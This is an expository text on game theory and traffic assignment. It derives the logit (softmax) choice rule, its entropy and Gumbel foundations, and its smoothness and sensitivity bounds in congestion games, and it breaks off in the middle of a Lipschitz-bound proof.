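# Logit smoothing of best responses in congestion and routing games, and its zero-noise limit

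## Congestion games and the jump in best responses

A congestion game models people who share resources, such as roads or communication lines, whose cost depends on how many people use them. Each player picks an option, such as a route to work, and is usually assumed to pick the one with the lowest cost given everyone else's choices. Under this assumption, behaviour jumps when the costs of two routes cross, because a player switches entirely from one to the other, however small the difference in cost. The logit choice rule, or softmax, replaces the jump with probabilities that change gradually with costs. A positive noise parameter sets how gradual the change is. As it shrinks to zero, the rule approaches exact cost minimization, and much of the theory concerns which equilibria, and which of the rule's convenient properties, remain in that limit.

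### Routes, links and players

Road traffic is the standard case. A network consists of links, which are stretches of road, and a route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. Sheffi (1985), in *Urban Transportation Networks*, a textbook on predicting traffic flows, gives every link a performance function, which relates the travel time on the link to the flow of vehicles through it. The function equals the free-flow time at zero flow, rises as vehicles get in each other's way and queue at intersections, and grows without bound as the flow nears the road's capacity. Travel time serves as a proxy for cost in general, partly because it is easy to measure and partly because most other things drivers dislike rise with it. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links, and the flow on a link is the sum of the flows on all the routes that use it. Commuters with different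 homes and workplaces therefore slow each other down if their routes share a bridge.

Congestion games can be defined without a road network. Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, defines them over any finite set of facilities, and each option is a subset of those facilities. He also allows costs that fall with use, as when a facility becomes more valuable as more people join it. Below, costs rise with use unless stated otherwise.

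An atomic game has finitely many players, each of whom adds a noticeable load to the links on their route, as when three haulage firms choose between two roads. In a nonatomic game the players form a continuum, so no single driver's switch changes any cost, and only the shares of traffic on each route matter. Nonatomic games are easier to analyse, and the usual justification for using them is that a city has many drivers.

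*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) proves conditions under which individual players can be treated as negligible. In its simplest example, n players choose between two parallel roads with the same increasing cost function, and each carries d/n of a total demand d. In the symmetric equilibrium, every player chooses each road with probability 1/2. The load on each road is then random, but its standard deviation is d/(2√n), which vanishes as n grows. The game has many other equilibria, in which some players commit to a road and the rest randomize, and all of them converge to the same even split. The general result covers players of unequal size with different sets of routes, provided that every player's weight goes to zero and total demand converges.

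The same work contains a second limit, in which each player keeps a weight of one but takes part only with a vanishing probability. The loads then stay random however large the population is, and follow Poisson distributions. Thursday-morning traffic counts from a road in Dublin over two years vary in roughly this way. Day-to-day fluctuation in traffic therefore does not prove that drivers choose routes noisily, since it can come entirely from changes in who is on the road.

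### Nash and Wardrop equilibrium

The standard solution of an atomic game is the Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies in which no player can lower his own cost by changing only his own strategy. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) let players use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over their options, and evaluated them by expected payoff. Nash said that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available against the other players' strategies in the second, and he defined an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself.

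The nonatomic counterpart is the Wardrop equilibrium, named after J. G. Wardrop, whose 1952 work Cominetti and colleagues credit with introducing the model. In this equilibrium, all the routes in use between each origin and destination cost the same, and no unused route costs less. The two definitions differ in that a player in an atomic game who considers a new route must add his own weight to the traffic there before comparing costs, whereas a driver in a nonatomic game can compare the current costs directly.

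### Potentials

Checking these conditions route by route is impractical in all but small networks. But congestion games have a single function, the potential, that tracks the cost change of each player who switches routes, and minimizing it gives an equilibrium.

For atomic games with players of equal weight, let n(e) be the number of players on link e and c(e, k) the cost of that link to each of its users when there are k of them. Rosenthal's potential is

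Φ = Σₑ [ c(e, 1) + c(e, 2) + … + c(e, n(e)) ].

When one player changes route, Φ loses the terms for his old costs and gains the terms for his new ones, so it changes by exactly as much as his own cost. At a minimizer of Φ, therefore, no player can lower his cost by switching, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. A minimizer always exists because there are finitely many profiles. This argument underlies Rosenthal's (1973) result in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* that players in such a game need not randomize to reach equilibrium. The argument fails when players have unequal weights, and in general only mixed-strategy equilibria are then certain to exist.

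For nonatomic games the sum over players becomes an integral over flow. If f(e) is the flow on link e and c(e, w) its cost at flow w, Beckmann's potential is

V = Σₑ ∫₀^f(e) c(e, w) dw.

Moving a small amount of traffic from one route to another changes V, per unit moved, by the cost of the new route minus the cost of the old. At a minimizer, therefore, no route in use costs more than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. V is named after Beckmann, of Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), whose *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* is a RAND study of congestion and the efficient use of transport systems. Sheffi warns against reading any behavioural meaning into V, since no driver minimizes it. Its usefulness became clear only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when researchers found algorithms that could minimize it on real networks.

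Sandholm proves that the equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order (Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for an optimum of the potential V. When link costs rise with flow, V is convex and every equilibrium minimizes it, but when costs fall with flow, an equilibrium may not minimize V. Suppose the costs of two options fall at the same rate as more people take them. An even split is an equilibrium because both options cost the same, but it maximizes V, and any small imbalance would draw the population away from it.

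V also exists only if an extra user of route i raises the cost of route j by as much as an extra user of j raises the cost of i. This symmetry holds automatically when routes interact only through the links they share. It can fail when the flow on one road delays traffic on another, as at a junction where one stream must give way.

### A two-route example

One unit of traffic travels from an origin to a destination by route A or route B. If a share x takes A, the costs are

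cost of A = 1 + x,  cost of B = 2(1 − x).

Route A has a fixed cost of 1, while route B is free when empty but its cost rises twice as fast with traffic. The costs are equal, at 4/3, when a share x = 1/3 of travellers takes A, and this is the only Wardrop equilibrium. Beckmann's potential is V(x) = x + x²/2 + (1 − x)². Its derivative, 3x − 1, is the cost of A minus the cost of B, so V reaches its minimum of 5/6 at x = 1/3. This minimum is not the travellers' total cost, which is 4/3 at equilibrium and would fall to 5/4 if they split evenly.

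An atomic version has three players who each carry a third of the traffic. The costs depend on how many of them take A:

| Players on A | Cost of A | Cost of B | Rosenthal's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (empty) | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 10/3 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 2/3 | 11/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 (empty) | 5 |

The potential is lowest with one player on A, the same division of traffic as in the nonatomic game, but the players' incentives differ. All three players have a cost of 4/3 and strictly prefer to stay where they are, because switching routes would raise the cost to 2 for the player on A and to 5/3 for either player on B. In the nonatomic game at x = 1/3, every driver is indifferent between the routes, so a driver's own preferences don't explain why a third of them should be on A.

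### The best response and its jump

A best response is any option of least cost given what the others do. For the population in the two-route example, the best response to a current share x is the share that would take A if every driver chose a cheapest route at the present costs:

- if x is below 1/3, route A is cheaper and the response is 1;
- if x is above 1/3, route B is cheaper and the response is 0;
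- if x is exactly 1/3, the costs tie and the response is any number from 0 to 1.

The graph of the best response against x is flat at height 1 until x = 1/3, where it drops vertically to 0 and then stays there. An equilibrium is a share that is a best response to itself, so it is a point where the graph meets the diagonal. This happens only once, at x = 1/3, a third of the way up the vertical segment where the best response jumps.

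Replacing the vertical segment with a single point generally removes the equilibrium. Suppose all drivers take A in a tie. Each x then has a single response, but no share is a response to itself, because every x up to 1/3 leads to 1 and every x above 1/3 leads to 0. Sending all drivers to B in a tie also removes the equilibrium. Only a rule that sends exactly a third of the drivers to A preserves it, and writing that rule requires already knowing the equilibrium. The theory therefore uses a correspondence, a map that assigns a set of responses to each state.

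Because of the jump, proving that an equilibrium exists requires a stronger theorem than Brouwer's. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point, but it does not apply to set-valued maps. At David Gale's suggestion, Nash used Kakutani's extension, which requires that the set of responses to each state be convex and that the graph be closed, so that limits of best responses are themselves best responses. In the two-route example, the vertical segment provides both properties. Where a potential exists, minimizing it proves existence without either theorem, so the jump complicates existence proofs most in games without a potential, such as many with players of unequal weight.

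A second difficulty is that the derivative of the best response does not show how the equilibrium changes with costs. The derivative is zero away from x = 1/3 and undefined at 1/3, yet the equilibrium moves smoothly when the costs change. If we add a small toll δ to route A, the equilibrium share becomes (1 − δ)/3, a fall of a third of a unit of traffic per unit of toll. To find that rate, we have to set the costs of the used routes equal, so we must already know which routes are in use.

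If all drivers in the example start on B and play exact best responses each day, the share on A alternates between 0 and 1 forever. When everyone is on B, route B costs 2 and A costs 1, so they all move to A. Then A costs 2 and B costs 0, so they all move back. Every driver has a cost of 2 every day, although a different split would give everyone a cost of 4/3.

Traffic planners ran into this problem with early assignment methods, which loaded all trips onto the currently fastest route, recomputed the travel times and repeated the step. Sheffi works through a case with ten units of flow and three parallel roads whose free-flow times are 10, 20 and 25. The first loading puts all the traffic on the first road, where the time rises from 10 to 947. The next moves it all to the second road, where the time becomes 137, and the one after that moves it back. The third road never gets any traffic,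 although it carries about a sixth of the flow at equilibrium. The US Federal Highway Administration adopted a modified procedure that averaged successive travel times and then the last four loadings, but in this case it still left the three roads with unequal times of 13.7, 27.3 and 26.8.

Moving everyone at once is part of the problem. Exact best responses do lead to equilibrium if only a suitable fraction of the traffic shifts at each step. An algorithm that picks the fraction by minimizing Beckmann's potential brings the three travel times to between 25.4 and 25.7 after five steps. But the best response itself is still sensitive to small changes. In the two-route example, all drivers choose A when x is 0.333 and B when x is 0.334, although the routes' costs differ by at most 0.002. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, object to this jump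 in models where players revise their choices gradually. There, exact best responses produce a discontinuous differential inclusion, in which the rate of change at a tie can be any member of a set, instead of an ordinary differential equation with a single well-defined path.

### The logit formula

The sharp response is also a strong claim about people. It requires, as Sheffi points out, that drivers know the travel time on every possible route, never choose wrongly and all behave alike. He relaxes the claim by letting each driver perceive travel times with a random error. Hofbauer and Sandholm likewise add a random disturbance to each player's payoffs before he picks the best option. For one particular distribution of the disturbances, the probability of choosing option i takes the logit form

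P(i) = exp(−cᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ/ε),

where cᵢ is the cost of option i and the sum runs over all the options.

The noise parameter ε is in units of cost, so ε = 0.1 represents more noise when costs are in hours than when they are in minutes. Its reciprocal θ = 1/ε is the precision. Many authors write λ or β for the precision, or call it the inverse temperature; Hofbauer and Sandholm write η for the noise. Choice is nearly uniform over the options when ε is large and close to exact cost minimization when ε is small. The formula is undefined at ε = 0, so ε = 0 denotes exact minimization by convention.

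In the two-route example the formula sends to A a share

1 / (1 + exp((3x − 1)/ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the response is 73% at x = 0.3 and 12% at x = 0.4. Increasing x from 0.333 to 0.334 now moves less than 1% of the population, whereas before it moved everyone. The response is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies, and it is differentiable everywhere. At x = 1/3 the response is one half for every positive ε, but the Wardrop equilibrium requires one third, so the noise shifts the equilibrium as well as smoothing the response.

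## Two derivations of the logit choice rule

Two accounts of how a player chooses lead to the same logit formula. In the first, the player always takes the option that looks fastest, but random errors distort the travel times he sees. In the second, he sees the travel times correctly and chooses the probabilities themselves, with a penalty that grows as they concentrate on fewer options. The first account describes how real drivers might choose, while the second yields the soft minimum, from which bounds on the rule's accuracy follow in a few lines. The running example has three routes, which take 10, 11 and 14 minutes, and a noise parameter ε of 2 minutes.

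### Random errors in perceived costs

Suppose a player perceives the cost of option i as cᵢ − Gᵢ, where the errors G₁, …, Gₙ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution with scale ε:

Pr(Gᵢ ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t/ε)).

The distribution has a long right tail. Its variance is π²ε²/6 (Bierlaire, *Derivation of the logit model*), so its standard deviation is about 1.28ε. Its mean is about 0.58ε, which lowers every perceived cost equally and so does not affect the choice.

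The Gumbel error Gᵢ is subtracted from the cost because the usual derivation adds it to the payoff, and a payoff is minus a cost. Adding Gᵢ to the costs instead would not give the logit formula when there are three or more options. With only two, the sign makes no difference, because the difference between two Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, which is symmetric.

To carry out the derivation, let Uᵢ = Gᵢ − cᵢ be the perceived payoff of option i, and write aᵢ = exp(−cᵢ/ε) and Z = a₁ + … + aₙ. The probability that Uⱼ lies below a level t is exp(−aⱼ exp(−t/ε)). Differentiating the same expression for option i gives the density of Uᵢ at t:

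(aᵢ/ε) exp(−t/ε) exp(−aᵢ exp(−t/ε)).

The player chooses i at level t if all the other payoffs lie below t. Because the errors are independent, we can multiply the probabilities, and the terms a₁, …, aₙ add up to Z in the exponent. Integrating over all levels t gives

P(i) = ∫ (aᵢ/ε) exp(−t/ε) exp(−Z exp(−t/ε)) dt.

Now substitute s = exp(−t/ε). The factor (1/ε) exp(−t/ε) dt becomes ds, up to a sign that the reversed limits cancel, and

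P(i) = aᵢ ∫₀^∞ exp(−Zs) ds = aᵢ/Z,

which is the logit formula. In the example, the three routes get 57%, 35% and 8% of the choices.

Bierlaire reaches the formula faster by using the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also Gumbel. He can therefore merge all of an option's competitors into one composite rival and apply the two-option formula. The derivation also shows how a program can draw a random choice from the logit rule without computing Z, by adding a Gumbel error to each payoff and choosing the option with the largest total. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this the Gumbel trick.

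### An entropy penalty on mixed strategies

In the second account the player chooses a mixed strategy p = (p₁, …, pₙ). Its entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is zero if he picks one option for certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, if he picks all n options with equal probability. He minimizes expected cost minus ε times entropy:

Σ pᵢcᵢ + ε Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1.

With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the first-order condition for each option is

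cᵢ + ε(ln pᵢ + 1) = μ, so pᵢ = exp((μ − ε)/ε) · exp(−cᵢ/ε).

The first factor is the same for every option, and the constraint fixes it at 1/Z, which again gives the logit formula. The slope of p ln p goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero, so shifting a little probability onto an unused option always lowers the objective. Every option therefore has positive probability at the optimum. The objective is strictly convex, so the solution is unique. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, contrast this with the problem without entropy, which has multiple solutions whenever the best options tie.

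In a nonatomic game, p can also stand for the division of traffic, in which case no individual driver has to randomize. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) describes a representative agent who chooses these shares for the population and prefers some diversification.

Since ln pᵢ = −cᵢ/ε − ln Z at the solution, the cost terms in the objective cancel, and its optimal value is

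M(c) = −ε ln Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ/ε).

This is the soft minimum. Its derivative with respect to cᵢ is exp(−cᵢ/ε)/Z, which is P(i), so its gradient is the vector of choice probabilities. If roadworks add one second to a route, M rises by about one second times the share of players on that route. The players also adjust their probabilities, but near an optimum small adjustments have no first-order effect on M.

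In the random-error account, the soft minimum M is the expected value of the lowest perceived cost, provided the errors are shifted to have mean zero. It is less than the player's expected actual cost. Sheffi calls the corresponding quantity for payoffs the satisfaction, and notes that it can only improve when travellers gain an option that leaves the others unchanged. For example, if a single route of cost c is joined by an identical one, the soft minimum falls from c to c − ε ln 2, although the true minimum is still c.

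### Bounds on the soft minimum and the expected cost

Let m be the lowest of the n costs. One of the terms in Z is exp(−m/ε), and no term is larger, so

exp(−m/ε) ≤ Z ≤ n exp(−m/ε).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −ε, which reverses the inequalities, gives

m − ε ln n ≤ M(c) ≤ m.

The soft minimum equals the lower bound when all the costs are equal, and it approaches the upper bound when one cost is far lower than the rest.

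A bound on what the logit chooser actually pays follows from the penalized problem. Let E be his expected cost, Σ P(i)cᵢ. His probabilities minimize expected cost minus ε times entropy, so they do at least as well as taking a cheapest option for certain, which has cost m and entropy zero. Hence E − εH(P) ≤ m, and since entropy never exceeds ln n,

m ≤ E ≤ m + ε ln n.

*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) uses a similar entropy argument to prove the same bound for a learning algorithm that picks its actions by the logit rule. In the example, the soft minimum is 8.89 minutes, above its lower bound of 7.80, and the expected cost is 10.66 minutes, below its upper bound of 12.20.

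The bound on expected cost is loose because entropy reaches ln n only when all the costs are equal, and then no choice is a mistake. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024), a reinforcement learning paper, proves that the excess is at most ε W((n − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(x) exp(W(x)) = x. The excess reaches this value when the n − 1 inferior options all have the same cost, which exceeds the lowest cost by ε(1 + W((n − 1)/e)). With a smaller gap, each mistake would add less to the cost, and with a larger gap, the player would make fewer mistakes. For two options the sharper bound is 0.28ε instead of 0.69ε, and for the three routes in the example it is 0.93 minutes instead of 2.20.

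For large n the two bounds grow at the same rate, and on road networks n can be very large. A trip through 20 junctions with a choice of two parallel roads after each has more than a million possible routes. But ln n is then just under 14, and even the looser bound grows only in proportion to the number of junctions. Both bounds concern averages, and the exponential rule can't guarantee that a player never picks a very bad option, because it gives every option a positive probability, as Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimal Approximation*.

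### Other errors and other penalties

Gumbel errors match the entropy penalty, and many other error distributions also have a matching penalty. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that if the errors have a joint density that is positive everywhere, and the choice probabilities are continuously differentiable in the costs, then there is a strictly convex function R(p) such that the choice probabilities minimize Σ pᵢcᵢ + R(p). This function becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero. The errors can be correlated and can have different distributions.

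The proof starts from a symmetry. A small rise in the cost of option j sends players to option i at the same rate as a small rise in the cost of i sends players to j, because both rates count the players who are on the point of switching between the two. It follows that the choice probabilities are the gradient of a single function, the expected lowest perceived cost M(c). The penalty is the Legendre transform of this function,

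R(p) = max over c of [ M(c) − Σ pᵢcᵢ ].

For Gumbel errors with mean zero, the maximum occurs at cᵢ = −ε ln pᵢ. At this point M is zero and R equals the entropy penalty ε Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The converse is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm's counterexample is the penalty R(p) = −Σ ln pᵢ, which gives the rule pᵢ = 1/(cᵢ − μ), with μ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With four or more options, no distribution of random errors reproduces this rule.

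Random errors impose more structure than a penalty does. A player with random errors chooses i if, for every other option j, the difference Gⱼ − Gᵢ is no larger than the cost gap cⱼ − cᵢ. P(i) is therefore a joint cumulative distribution function of the cost gaps, and such a function must assign every box of values a non-negative probability. So raising the cost of j can't lower P(i), and this effect can't weaken when the cost of k rises too. Similar conditions hold for larger groups of options. A convex penalty guarantees only that M is concave. Feng and colleagues identify these conditions on higher derivatives as the exact difference between the two classes. They prove that the classes coincide for two options and give examples with three options in which they differ. Some penalties make options complements, so that improving one raises the probability of another, which can't happen with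 random errors.

*Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment* (2023) applies the penalty approach to flows through a network rather than to a list of separate routes. The traveller chooses a pattern of flow that carries one unit from origin to destination, and the penalty applies to that pattern.

### What is special to logit

Under the logit rule, the odds between two options are

P(i)/P(j) = exp((cⱼ − cᵢ)/ε).

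The ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on the costs or number of the other options. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Rodríguez recounts that Luce derived the formula from it in 1959.

The assumption that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged is often too strong. *Discussion of modeling assumptions* gives the standard counterexample, in which a traveller chooses between a car, a blue bus and a red bus, and the two buses offer identical service. Suppose he would take the car half the time if only the blue bus ran. Adding the red bus leaves the odds between car and blue bus even, so the logit rule gives each option a probability of one third, although the red bus gives him no reason to drive less often. Daganzo and Sheffi (1977) criticized logit for a related weakness on heavily overlapping routes in *On Stochastic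 Models of Traffic Assignment*.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that, among independent errors with a common distribution, only the Gumbel yields Luce's property once people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. For pairs alone, other distributions also yield it, and the normal errors that the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in his 1927 model of choice give almost the same predictions as Gumbel errors.

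Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a milder premise. A person choosing among coffee, tea and milk should have the same total probability of choosing coffee when offered k identical servings of each drink instead of one. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this for every k. A modeller who assumes independent, identically distributed errors and accepts this premise must therefore also accept the result about buses. Independence is the assumption to give up, because whatever makes a traveller misjudge the blue bus probably makes him misjudge the red one too.

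Under many choice rules, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to a positive weight that depends only on that option's cost. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that, among smooth rules of this kind whose weights fall as cost rises, only logit can be derived from either random errors or an admissible penalty.

Adding the same constant to all costs also leaves the logit probabilities unchanged, as it does in every model with additive errors whose distribution does not depend on the costs. This property distinguishes logit from the power rule that Epasto and colleagues study, which weights each option by a power of its value. Multiplying all values by a constant leaves the power rule's probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. Under logit, a five-minute difference between routes has the same effect on drivers' choices for a ten-minute trip as for a two-hour one, which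 is doubtful if drivers' errors grow with the length of the trip.

In probit, the model with normal errors, adding the same constant to every cost again leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Probit also gives every option a positive probability, varies smoothly with costs and has a matching penalty, but it has no closed formula for more than two options. Sheffi reports that numerical integration requires too much computation beyond four or five options, and that an approximation which treats the larger of two normal variables as normal loses accuracy as options are added. The alternative is simulation, which draws errors repeatedly and counts how often each option is best. Unlike logit, probit allows correlated errors, so it can treat the two buses as near-copies of each other.

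### What the noise parameter measures

Random errors and penalties can produce the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone what ε stands for. The interpretation matters for the zero-noise limit because only some interpretations give a reason to expect ε to shrink.

Sheffi interprets the noise as perception error. Drivers judge travel times differently, partly because of conditions such as weather and lighting, and the average perceived time equals the actual time. In the example, the standard deviation of the error is about 2.6 minutes. Better information would reduce the error, so exact minimization is a natural limit under this interpretation. The interpretation also implies that drivers expect a trip of 8.89 minutes on average, the soft minimum, but take 10.66, because they tend to pick a route whose time they have underestimated.

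If the errors are differences in taste, the random term is part of the cost each driver really bears. One driver may like the coast road, for example, while another avoids tunnels. The 8.89 minutes is then the true average cost, with these tastes converted into minutes. The drivers are not making mistakes, so more information about travel times gives no reason for ε to fall. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005) consider large disturbances natural where the preference for variety is at least as strong as the preferences that the game's payoffs describe. For small random influences on behaviour, they follow the game theorist John Harsanyi and concentrate the disturbances near zero. They also allow a mixture in which large disturbances are rare.

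The penalty account suggests that people randomize on purpose. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) traces this idea to Machina (1985) and cites growing descriptive evidence for it. A liking for variety need not fade with experience. But Hofbauer and Sandholm note that the penalty can also be a cost of control, where concentrating on a single option takes more effort. Multiplying all costs by ten has the same effect on the logit rule as dividing ε by ten, so if the cost of control stays fixed, choices become more exact as the stakes rise.

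Costly attention can also lead to the logit rule. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) proves that every model with additive random errors has an equivalent in which people decide how much to learn about their options before choosing. For logit, the equivalent model uses the information cost from Matějka and McKay (2015), which is based on mutual information, a measure of how much the choice reveals about the true costs. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) obtains this match for options that look alike in advance. If some routes look better from the start, the chooser favours them more than the plain formula predicts. In this interpretation, a lower information cost means a lower ε.

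Finally, ε can be a purely mathematical device that makes a set-valued problem single-valued and smooth. The analyst can then make it as small as desired. With n options, setting ε = δ/ln n keeps the expected excess cost below δ. Epasto and colleagues show that, when sensitivity to costs is measured by relative changes in the probabilities, no other rule with this guarantee is less sensitive than logit by more than a constant factor. For absolute changes, they construct a piecewise linear rule that is often less sensitive than logit and never picks an option whose cost is more than δ above the minimum.

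## Why the choice probabilities are continuously differentiable

Under the logit rule, the choice probabilities have continuous partial derivatives with respect to the costs and the noise parameter ε for every positive ε, even when costs tie. These derivatives are variances and covariances of the player's random choice, divided by powers of ε, and they limit how strongly traffic can react to a delay or a toll.

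### Smoothness in costs and noise together

Let the costs c₁, …, cₙ be any real numbers and ε any positive number. Computing the logit probability pᵢ = exp(−cᵢ/ε)/Z takes four operations, and each is smooth, meaning infinitely differentiable:

- dividing each −cⱼ by ε, which is smooth because ε is not zero;
- taking exponentials;
- adding the exponentials to get Z;
- dividing exp(−cᵢ/ε) by Z, which is smooth because Z is a sum of positive numbers and so is never zero.

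A composition of smooth functions is smooth, so pᵢ is an infinitely differentiable function of all the costs and ε together. This argument holds no matter which option has the lowest cost, and fails only at ε = 0, where −cⱼ/ε is undefined.

With two routes, the true minimum cost has a kink where their costs tie. Raising the cost of the cheaper route raises the minimum by the same amount until the tie, and raising it further has no effect. The same kind of kink arises in medical statistics. In *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate how well patients would do on average if each received the best treatment for them. If two treatments work equally well for some share of the patients, this average is not differentiable in the expected outcomes, and standard confidence intervals fail. They therefore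 replace the best outcome with a softmax-weighted mean of the outcomes, which is twice continuously differentiable at any fixed positive noise level.

### The response to costs

Taking logarithms gives

ln pᵢ = −cᵢ/ε − ln Z.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to cⱼ is −pⱼ/ε. So ln pᵢ changes at the rate −(1 − pᵢ)/ε when option i's own cost rises, and at the rate pⱼ/ε when the cost of another option j rises. Multiplying by pᵢ gives

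∂pᵢ/∂cᵢ = −pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/ε and, for j ≠ i, ∂pᵢ/∂cⱼ = pᵢpⱼ/ε.

In the earlier example, the three routes of 10, 11 and 14 minutes get 57%, 35% and 8% of the choices when ε is 2 minutes. Delaying the fastest route lowers its probability at a rate of 12.2 percentage points per minute. Of these, 10.0 points go to the 11-minute route and 2.2 to the 14-minute route, in proportion to their existing shares. The derivative approximates the effect of even a full minute's delay well, since that delay lowers the probability by 12.4 points.

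Together the derivatives form the Jacobian matrix

J = −(1/ε)(diag(p) − pp′),

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp′ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, a study of games with very large populations, point out that diag(p) − pp′ is a covariance matrix. To see this, record the player's choice as a list of n numbers, with a 1 for the option he picks and a 0 for every other. The i-th number has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The i-th and j-th have covariance −pᵢpⱼ, because he cannot pick both options.

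If all the costs change at once, with cᵢ rising at the rate vᵢ, then pᵢ changes at the rate −pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)/ε, where v̄ = Σ pⱼvⱼ is the average of the rates under p. An option therefore loses probability when its cost rises faster than the average. If we multiply each change in probability by vᵢ and add up the results, we get −Var(v)/ε, where Var(v) is the variance of the rates under p. A variance is never negative, so on balance probability never moves toward the options whose costs rise fastest. Gao and Pavel call the corresponding property for payoffs the monotonicity of softmax.

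The mean cost, c̄ = Σ pᵢcᵢ, can respond to a delay in a surprising way. Its derivative, which Whitehouse and colleagues give for payoffs, is

∂c̄/∂cₖ = pₖ[1 − (cₖ − c̄)/ε].

The 1 in the brackets is the extra cost to players who stay on route k, and the other term comes from players who leave it. If route k's cost exceeds the mean by more than ε, the mean falls when route k gets slower. In the example the mean is 10.66 minutes, and the 14-minute route meets this condition. Delaying that route by one minute shortens the average trip by about three seconds, provided that the other two routes do not slow down as traffic moves to them. The soft minimum never falls when a route gets slower, because its derivative with respect to route k's cost is pₖ, which is positive.

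### The response to noise

When ε changes, the term −cᵢ/ε has derivative cᵢ/ε², and ln Z has derivative c̄/ε². Therefore

∂pᵢ/∂ε = pᵢ(cᵢ − c̄)/ε².

More noise moves probability from routes that are faster than the mean travel time to routes that are slower. A route's share can rise at first and fall later, because the mean rises with ε. At ε = 2 minutes, the mean is 10.66 minutes, so more noise increases the 11-minute route's share. That share peaks at 36% when ε is about 3.6 minutes and the mean reaches 11 minutes, and then falls toward one third.

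Multiplying each derivative by cᵢ and adding them up gives the rate at which mean cost rises:

dc̄/dε = Σ pᵢcᵢ(cᵢ − c̄)/ε² = Var(c)/ε².

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove an equivalent result using ln Z in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a study of how to adjust the confidence of machine-learning classifiers. In terms of costs, the first derivative of ln Z with respect to the precision θ = 1/ε is −c̄, and the second is Var(c). In the example, the variance is 1.16 square minutes, so mean travel time rises by 0.29 minutes per minute of noise. Three quarters of the variance comes from the 14-minute route, although only 8% of players choose it.

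The derivative with respect to the precision θ is dpᵢ/dθ = −pᵢ(cᵢ − c̄). This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory with θ in place of time, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. So if costs stay fixed, raising θ from zero moves the logit probabilities along the same path as the strategy shares in a population that starts evenly divided and evolves by this equation.

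Entropy also rises with the noise ε, at the rate Var(c)/ε³, as *Jeva* (2026) shows for the attention weights of neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro describe a more general result that covers many other measures of spread. For example, the probability of the most likely option never rises with ε.

They also warn that averages over cases with different inputs need not become more even as noise increases. Suppose that road A is cheaper by 10 for half of the drivers, and road B is cheaper by 1 for the other half. With almost no noise, traffic splits evenly. At ε = 1, nearly all of the first half still take A, but 27% of the second half now take it too, so A carries 63% of the traffic.

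### Two routes, with and without a tie

Suppose the costs of two routes differ by g, and let p be the probability of choosing the costlier one. Then p falls at rate p(1 − p)/ε as that route's cost rises, and it grows at rate g·p(1 − p)/ε² as ε rises.

| Cost gap | ε | Probability of the dearer route | Fall per unit of its own cost | Rise per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
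| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0045% | 0.00045 | 0.0045 |
| 0 (tie) | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.1 | 50% | 2.5 | 0 |

Cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 makes a route's choice probability ten times more sensitive to cost when the two routes cost the same, but more than 400 times less sensitive when their costs differ by 1. For any ε, the probability falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the route goes from costing much less than the other to costing much more, so a steeper fall near equal costs leaves less of a fall elsewhere. The slope is at least half its maximum when the costs differ by at most 1.76ε in either direction.

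### Bounds on the response

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that, for any two sets of costs, the distance between the resulting choice probabilities is at most L times the distance between the costs. A bound on the Jacobian that holds for every set of costs gives such a constant, because the total response is the sum of the small responses along the straight line from the old costs to the new ones.

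Gao and Pavel proved that 1/ε is a valid Lipschitz constant when both distances are Euclidean. The smallest valid constant is 1/(2ε). *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) lists eight other works that assume the larger value.

The lost factor of two comes from one step in Gao and Pavel's proof. For a direction v with Σ vᵢ² = 1, they need to bound the variance

Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)².

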